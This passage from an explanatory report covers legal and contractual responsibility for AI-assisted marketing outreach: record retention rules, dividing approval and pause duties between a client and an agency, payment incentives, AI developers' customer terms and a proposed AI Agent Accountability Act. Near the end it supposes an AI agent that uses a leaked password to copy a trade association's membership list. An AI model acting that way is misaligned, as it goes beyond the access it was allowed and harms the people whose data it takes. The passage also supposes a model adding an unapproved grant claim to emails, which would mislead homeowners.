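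Even an exempt company must obey the restrictions on calling hours and on calling people who have objected. One defence to a claim that it called someone who had objected depends on having kept a list of objectors' numbers. The company may not use that list for any other purpose. In the wrong-list case, the agency used its opt-out list to place 100 sales calls, contrary to the list's permitted purpose.

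### Keeping records in Europe

The EU AI Act has a much simpler rule. *Article 26*, on the European Commission's site, requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. *Article 19*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies an equivalent duty to the companies that develop such systems, and the page lists the postponed starting dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

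Selling insulation will usually fall outside these duties, as it does outside those on human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the dates, also narrows one route into the high-risk category. AI used only for automation, service efficiency or convenience no longer counts as performing a safety function. An operator that falls within the Act, such as a recruiter whose system targets job advertisements, would have to keep the system's logs. Article 26's paragraph on logs does not require a record of why someone approved the advertisement.

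Data protection law applies to far more outreach, and it both requires records and limits them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, a company that relies on consent must be able to prove that the person gave it. But the company may collect only the personal data it needs, and keep that data only as long as necessary. Neither law sets a fixed period, so the company has to choose one for each purpose and be able to justify it.

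| Record | How long to keep it |
|---|---|
| US call records, consents and opt-outs | Five years from creation |
| US scripts and recorded messages | Five years after last use |
| US contracts with calling suppliers | Five years after expiry |
| Automatic logs of high-risk AI in the EU | At least six months |
| Other personal data in the EU and Britain | No longer than its purpose requires |

If the insulation agency kept everything for five years, it would have about 5 million emails and 756,000 calls, mostly concerning people who never bought anything. A thief who copied the archive would learn who owns an older house and perhaps, from the transcripts, who lives alone. In Europe, the agency would also struggle to justify keeping it all.

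The agency can keep much less and still answer the four questions about the wrong list, because those answers came from file fingerprints, times and the names of four employees. It could therefore keep the decision entries for years, delete most message texts and recordings after a few months, and keep the ones that people complained about. It should keep the address or number of anyone who opts out, because otherwise it might buy the same details next year and contact that person again. Reviewers have rights too, since a record of how many seconds Maria spent on each email is personal data about her. The agency should tell her what it will use the timings for.

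Removing an entry from a chain of hashes breaks the chain, which makes deletion awkward. A common solution is to store the homeowner's details in a separate file and put only a hash of them in the chain. The agency can then delete the file and leave the chain intact. But a plain hash of an email address gives little protection, since anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match. The software should add a long random number to the details before hashing them, store that number in the same file, and delete both together. Nian and colleagues mention methods of this kind but have not established which ones preserve enough evidence for an audit.

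### Does a good record help the other side?

Records can be used as evidence against the agency, so a cautious adviser might tell it to write down as little as possible. The ICO proved its case against Home Improvement Marketing with an invoice, a script and messages from the director's own devices. Dish paid three times the jury's award because of what it had known. If Maria had had to wait for the client until 13:00 on the wrong-list day, the complaint entry would show that the agency had been warned before it placed the last 225 calls. In the United States, claims for those calls would start at $112,500 if no recipient had consented, and a judge who found that the agency had knowingly broken the law could raise them to $337,500.

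The adviser is right that a record can be used against the company that keeps it, but destroying or omitting the record doesn't remove the other evidence. The recipient still has her timestamped complaint email, and the phone company may have a list of the calls. The company would lose its own evidence that Maria opened the complaint within six minutes, paused the campaign 14 minutes later, and had never approved the file. In *Juarez*, the dispute over "Don't text me anymore", the company could answer the claim only because it had kept the recipient's reply.

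Missing consent records do the most damage because the company must prove consent. If a day's 600 recipients all claim that they never agreed to AI calls, the agency faces at least $300,000 in claims. Complete consent records would give it a good defence, which it may otherwise lack even if all 600 people did agree. The Professional Association for Customer Engagement, an industry group, supported keeping copies of recorded messages on the same grounds, telling the FTC that companies would be able to prove their compliance. Several other business groups objected to the cost, but the FTC noted that none of them had disputed its estimates.

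A company that defends a Do Not Call claim by citing its reasonable procedures needs records showing that its staff followed them. Its records will hurt its defence if they show that staff did not follow the procedures.

The National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small firms, argued that Congress had not given the FTC the power to require most of these records. The FTC answered that this reading would give telemarketers "a perverse incentive to commit deceptive and abusive practices while destroying any record". The FTC has an interest in requiring the records, because they make its cases easier to prove, but the incentive it describes is real. A rule that punished companies only for what they could be shown to have known would favour those that avoided finding out.

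American law deals with part of this problem through the rule on helping telemarketers that the government used against Dish. The rule applies to a helper who "knows or consciously avoids knowing" about certain violations (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). But a client that never thought to ask about complaints hasn't consciously avoided knowing about them, so its ignorance may still protect it. Allstate was in a better position because it did not know that Transfer Kings existed.

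A record of complaints is most damaging to a company that keeps calling anyway. If the agency pauses within 20 minutes of a complaint, the record limits the period in which it can be accused of calling knowingly. If it keeps calling for another month, each entry strengthens the case against it. This reasoning comes from legal rules and individual cases, not from a comparison of companies with and without good records, so it can't show how often keeping a record saves more than it costs.

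The agency can reduce the risk by having staff record facts and leave legal conclusions to a lawyer. A note that "ten of ten names checked are on the opt-out list" helps whoever has to fix the problem. Adding "we have broken the law again" gives that person no more useful information, and an opposing lawyer would quote it in court. Once the agency expects a lawsuit, it must also suspend routine deletion of relevant records, since American courts can penalise a party that fails to preserve evidence.

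A seller has less to gain from keeping no records of calls that the Telemarketing Sales Rule covers, because a missing record is itself a violation. The United States has no similar record-keeping rule for the campaign's 4,000 emails.

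## How can client, operator and reviewer divide the duties?

The agency's record of the day Jack Lowe loaded the wrong list shows that nobody approved the file. It can't show who was responsible for keeping an unapproved file out of the system unless somebody had been given that job. If the client and the agency never discussed it, each can honestly believe the other was responsible.

### Three ways to share the decisions

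The client can approve everything and leave the agency to carry it out. It can instead set limits and let the agency decide within them. Or the two companies can agree that certain risky steps need approval from both.

| Arrangement | Who has the information | Who bears the loss from a pause | Where a decision can fall between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client approves, the agency executes | The client knows its prices and offers, but the agency sees the replies | Mostly the client, which also decides when to pause | Facts the model adds after the client has approved the template |
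| The agency decides within limits | The agency, except for recent changes at the client | The client loses surveys through a pause it did not choose | Anything the limits don't mention |
| Both approve high-risk steps | Each has half | Both, and for longer if the restart needs two approvals | Checks that each company expects the other to make |

When the client approves everything, its approval can go out of date. The insulation company approved the discount while it was on offer and ended the offer a month later. The company may have thought that was enough, while the agency thought the approval stood until somebody withdrew it. An end date on every approval prevents this misunderstanding.

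Limits let the agency act faster. It might be allowed to write to owners of houses built before 1990, quote prices from a dated list, and send up to 4,000 emails a day. Suppose the model starts writing in its emails that a government grant will pay half the cost. If the limits cover prices but not grants, the agency may think the claim is allowed, while the client thinks it obviously isn't. The safer default is to refer anything new to the client. In Yan's experiment, participants who asked to be consulted approved most of what was referred to them, so the two companies should turn recurring questions into firm rules after a few weeks.

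Limits on what the system may offer bind only the companies that agreed to them. A homeowner who receives an offer of 20% off can't see that the agency's limit was 10%. The limit helps determine which company pays for the mistake, but the homeowner may still be able to hold one of the companies to the offer.

Two approvals may be less safe than one if each reviewer relies on the other. Suppose a reviewer at each company would catch 60% of faults by herself. If they work independently, both miss a fault 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so together they catch 84%. But if each reads less carefully because she knows the other is also checking, and catches only 30%, together they catch 51%, which is less than one careful reviewer would catch alone.

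The companies can avoid this by giving each reviewer different things to check. The client confirms the prices and claims, and the agency confirms that nobody on the list has opted out. Each company then checks what it is able to confirm, but nobody double-checks its work.

Joint approval is also slow. If each approver can be reached within an hour 80% of the time, both can be reached only 64% of the time. That delay is acceptable when launching a campaign but not when pausing one, so either company should be able to stop the system alone, even if both must agree to restart it.

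### Payment per lead or appointment

Suppose the campaign books 16 home surveys in an eight-hour day and the agency earns £20 for each, the price per lead on the invoice to Mathew Terry's company. The agency then earns £40 an hour, so the 90-minute pause on the wrong-list day would cost it £60 unless it made up the bookings later.

The agency may gain nothing by pausing outreach over a suspected fault, even though the fee it would lose is small. The agency benefits financially from pausing only when *p* × *H* is greater than *F*, where *p* is the chance that the fault is real, *H* is what the fault would cost the agency, and *F* is the lost fee. With a 10% chance of a real fault and a £60 fee, the fault would have to cost the agency more than £600. If the client bears all the legal risk, *H* is close to zero and the agency does best financially by carrying on.

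A monthly fee removes most of this problem, at least until the client starts judging the agency by its bookings. But small businesses have good reason to prefer paying per appointment, since they can count appointments more easily than they can judge an agency's work. They could keep that arrangement and add a standby payment of £40 for each hour the system is paused, capped at ten hours a month so the agency doesn't profit from staying idle.

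It is better for the client to make the standby payment for a pause even when the agency caused the fault, as it did on the wrong-list day, and to recover any losses separately. Otherwise, an agency employee who suspects her own company's mistake has a reason to keep quiet. The client should also refuse to pay for appointments with people who never consented to the call, which gives the agency a reason to check consent before it dials.

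Terry's company and the insurance agents in *Hossfeld* both paid for leads. But both cases came to light because the calls drew a complaint or a lawsuit, so they can't show whether agencies paid a monthly fee behave better.

### Who does what in the insulation campaign

The following division would suit the insulation campaign. The people named work for the agency.

| Duty | Accountable | Deputy | Deadline |
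|---|---|---|---|
| Contact list | Peter Walsh, campaign manager | Ruth Hill | Approved by 17:00 the day before use |
| Consent | The client's marketing director | The client's data protection officer | Proof checked before the list is used |
| Template and instructions | The client's sales manager | The client's marketing director | Before first use, then every 30 days |
| Exceptions | Maria Evans, reviewer | The second reviewer | Within two working hours |
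| Pause | The reviewer on duty | Peter Walsh | Within five minutes of seeing a trigger |
| Restart | Peter Walsh | The agency's managing director | Decision by 17:00 the same day |
| Complaints | The client's customer service manager | Ruth Hill | Read within 15 minutes during sending hours, answered within five working days |
| Records | The agency's systems administrator | Ruth Hill | Copy to the client by 18:00 each day |

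The accountable person doesn't have to do all the work. Maria can check the contact list, but Peter is accountable for it because he chooses the list and can configure the software to reject any unapproved file. The client is accountable for consent because the calls promote its business and a regulator will ask it for proof, even if the agency bought the numbers.

The person named in the pause row must act, but anyone at either company may press the pause button. The split in the complaints row works only if both companies automatically receive every complaint.

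Each deadline needs a default outcome in case someone misses it. If nobody has decided on an exception after two hours, the message stays unsent, and a paused campaign stays paused overnight.

On the day the campaign used the wrong list, Maria paused it 14 minutes after opening the complaint. With a five-minute deadline, she would have paused it nine minutes sooner and checked the names afterwards, preventing about 75 emails and 11 calls. If the complaint had been mistaken, she could have told Peter within minutes that it was safe to restart.

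### Clauses worth negotiating

A table like this can form part of the contract between client and agency, but it needs several clauses to support it.

The subcontracting clause should require the client's written permission for each company that will contact people on its behalf. After *Hossfeld*, a client may prefer to protect itself by banning subcontracting completely. A client that wants to control the calls should instead learn the subcontractor's name and make the agency impose the same duties on it, although this control gives the client a clearer legal connection to the calls.

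Many contracts require a minimum number of emails or appointments. A clause that allows stopping without penalty should therefore reduce that minimum in proportion to the length of the pause. Otherwise the agency has to make up the numbers afterwards, perhaps by sending emails faster than its reviewers can check them.

The contract should guarantee the client either a login to the records or a regular copy of them. During the working day, the client should also hear within an hour about any complaint or any warning from a mailbox provider, phone company or software supplier. A monthly total of complaints would arrive too late and leave out what people had complained about.

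An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses. The agency can reasonably cover losses from loading the wrong list, and the client can cover losses from supplying the wrong prices. The promise protects the other party only as far as the company that made it can pay. If a day's 600 unlawful calls led to $300,000 in damages and the agency had $50,000, the client would still have to pay the other $250,000. Insurance may not cover the shortfall, since many business liability policies exclude claims under the TCPA.

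Companies easily forget the handover at the end of the contract. The agency has to cancel any remaining follow-ups, since someone who enters the campaign on its last day may be due three more emails over the next nine days. It must give the client the opt-out list, the consent records and the decision records, and either transfer or delete the other personal data. It also can't close the email domain right away, because American law requires the unsubscribe link in a commercial email to work for at least 30 days after sending.

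None of these clauses binds the homeowner, who never signed the contract. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, a law firm that advises advertisers, notes that contracts can't always override statutory obligations or remove basic duties of care to outsiders. In Britain, the ICO can fine a client for instigating unlawful calls even if the contract makes the agency responsible for compliance. The client can try to recover the money from the agency, but a court may refuse to enforce a promise to reimburse a regulator's fine.

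### What AI developers require of their customers

The agency also has contracts with its own suppliers, usually on terms it could not negotiate. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* (2026) describes one example, the terms that took effect on 30 October 2026 for companies that use Meta's products for business, including advertisements, Facebook pages and WhatsApp Business accounts. Under these terms, companies are "solely responsible" for the AI features and the resulting content, and accept all the risks. They agree to the terms by continuing to use the products.

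Meta's Business Agents, which can answer customers' questions, have separate terms. These require a business to indemnify Meta against claims arising from the business's use of the agents, including Meta's legal fees. National Law Review gives the example of an agent that misstates a refund policy on WhatsApp. The business might then have to answer the customer's claim and also pay for Meta's defence, though a court might not enforce every such indemnity.

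It is reasonable for customers to answer for the facts they supply and the uses they choose, since Meta can't check every company's refund policy. It is much harder to justify making them bear all the losses from a model defect they could neither see nor fix. Critics object that Meta builds and controls the model, while the customer has the least insight into how it behaves.

The new terms also make a business responsible for content that contractors handle on its behalf. National Law Review points out that many organisations don't know how many accounts carry their brand, because agencies and marketing teams often own them. The previous terms, dated March 2024, also required agencies and anyone else using Meta's products for somebody else to ensure that the other party followed the rules, according to a clause preserved by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms. The insulation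 campaign would come under Meta's terms only if it used Meta's products, for instance by moving conversations to WhatsApp.

Anthropic makes each business customer responsible for all activity under its account. The customer must also warn its users to check factual statements in the model's output before relying on them. If the agency holds the account, it should give this warning to its reviewers. The homeowner who receives the email may never see the warning, because they probably don't count as a user of the software.

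Anthropic's revised usage policy applies from 12 November 2026. According to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), it requires oversight by a qualified person and disclosure that AI was involved when Anthropic's model Claude may influence someone's health, legal rights, finances, livelihood or access to essential services. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* adds that this person must have the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations. A reviewer who can only approve them would therefore not qualify.

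An ordinary email about loft insulation probably falls outside this requirement, but a voice agent that advised a pensioner to take out a loan for the work could fall within it. In an earlier update, Anthropic applied its high-risk requirements only to output that reaches consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The insulation campaign is aimed at homeowners, so that limit would not have exempted it.

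The policy applies to how people use the model, whoever holds the account. Marks & Clerk warns that a company offering a chatbot built on Claude may therefore be at risk from its own users' behaviour. An agency with one account for all its clients has a similar problem, because if one client breaches the policy, the agency could lose the account and every client's campaigns could stop.

OpenAI narrowed the terms of its ChatGPT Business Hub after lawyers objected. The Hub shows companies how their websites appear in ChatGPT and offers them a Business Agent, essentially a chatbot for their business. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that the original terms, published on 10 November 2026, appeared to make businesses give up certain legal claims unrelated to the Hub. OpenAI revised them on 18 November to limit this waiver to claims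 arising from a company's own Business Agent. One lawyer thought a business could still sue for damages, but not for a court order preventing certain uses of its customer data. These terms concern the Hub, so they don't settle who pays when an agency uses an OpenAI model in its own outreach software.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Some American politicians want to move part of the responsibility back to developers. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) contrasts the act with the "solely responsible" wording in contract terms, and argues that the law is shifting responsibility towards developers while those terms shift it away from them.

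The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the bill would also make the companies that run AI agents liable. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that the bill covers hacking. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to provide reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly" caused damage or loss by hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop either one.

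MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley's own description, in which users are liable when they deploy agents recklessly. That version would be easier to apply than one based on whether the software was reckless, because a court could examine what the operator knew and which precautions it took, whereas it is not obvious what recklessness means for software.

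The bill could matter if the agency told an AI agent to find new contacts and the agent used a leaked password to copy a trade association's membership list. The agency could then face a claim even if its contract with the developer or client assigned the risk to someone else. The bill would not help a homeowner who received the expired discount or a call she had not agreed to.

The bill is not law. On 18 November 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) included it among the proposals likely to feature in the Congress that begins in January 2027. If the bill is still pending when the current Congress ends, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The firm sees interest in AI legislation from both parties but considers the timing uncertain because different parties will control Congress and the White House. President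 Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation.

### How Singapore divides oversight

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, from a May meeting of researchers, companies and officials, treats oversight as a shared task. In a companion report on AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles grouped by stage. Those for design and development include giving an agent only the access it needs and making its actions auditable, while those for operation include human oversight and the ability to interrupt the agent. The report spreads responsibility across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, on the grounds that none of them can make an agent safe alone.

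Singapore's government published the voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is mainly for organisations that deploy agents, and it advises them to divide responsibilities among their own staff and outside suppliers, choose the points at which a person must approve an action, and check that this oversight works.

The two documents are compatible, but they raise different questions. For the insulation campaign, the companion report's approach would lead the agency to ask whether its supplier's pause button also stops queued messages, while the government framework would lead it to ask which employee has to press the button. The agency needs both answers. Neither document specifies who pays if one of those answers is wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe the Consensus as a scientific agreement on research priorities, not a policy document.

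### One named owner

Shared responsibility can leave everyone waiting for someone else to act, as may have happened at the escalator near Boston. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI agent to have a named owner. That person knows the job is theirs, and the client, a regulator or an angry homeowner has someone to ask. If Peter knows he will have to explain any unapproved list, he has a strong reason to make the software reject one.

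Naming one person can also hide what the organisation did wrong. Blaming and replacing the Knight Capital technician who missed a server would still have left the firm with no procedure for such an incident. A reviewer whose name is on an approval can likewise end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

Some current efforts to name individuals target people much more senior than a reviewer. Dickinson Wright reports that Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company. Unlike a reviewer, a chief executive can change budgets and deadlines, but may know nothing about a particular campaign.

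The best owner for a decision is therefore the most junior person who can both understand it and change the conditions that affect it. In the insulation campaign, that is Maria for a single doubtful email and Peter for the number of emails she has to read. Suppose Peter doubles the volume to 8,000 emails a day and keeps the same two reviewers. The emails flagged as risky rise from 120 to 240, and at three minutes each they take 12 of the 14 available hours. The list, the random sample and the recorded calls need another eight hours, so the reviewers are six hours short every day. Maria is still listed as the owner of the exceptions, even though Peter caused the shortfall. The table needs a ninth row that makes Peter the owner of daily volume and requires him to show that there are enough review hours before he raises it.
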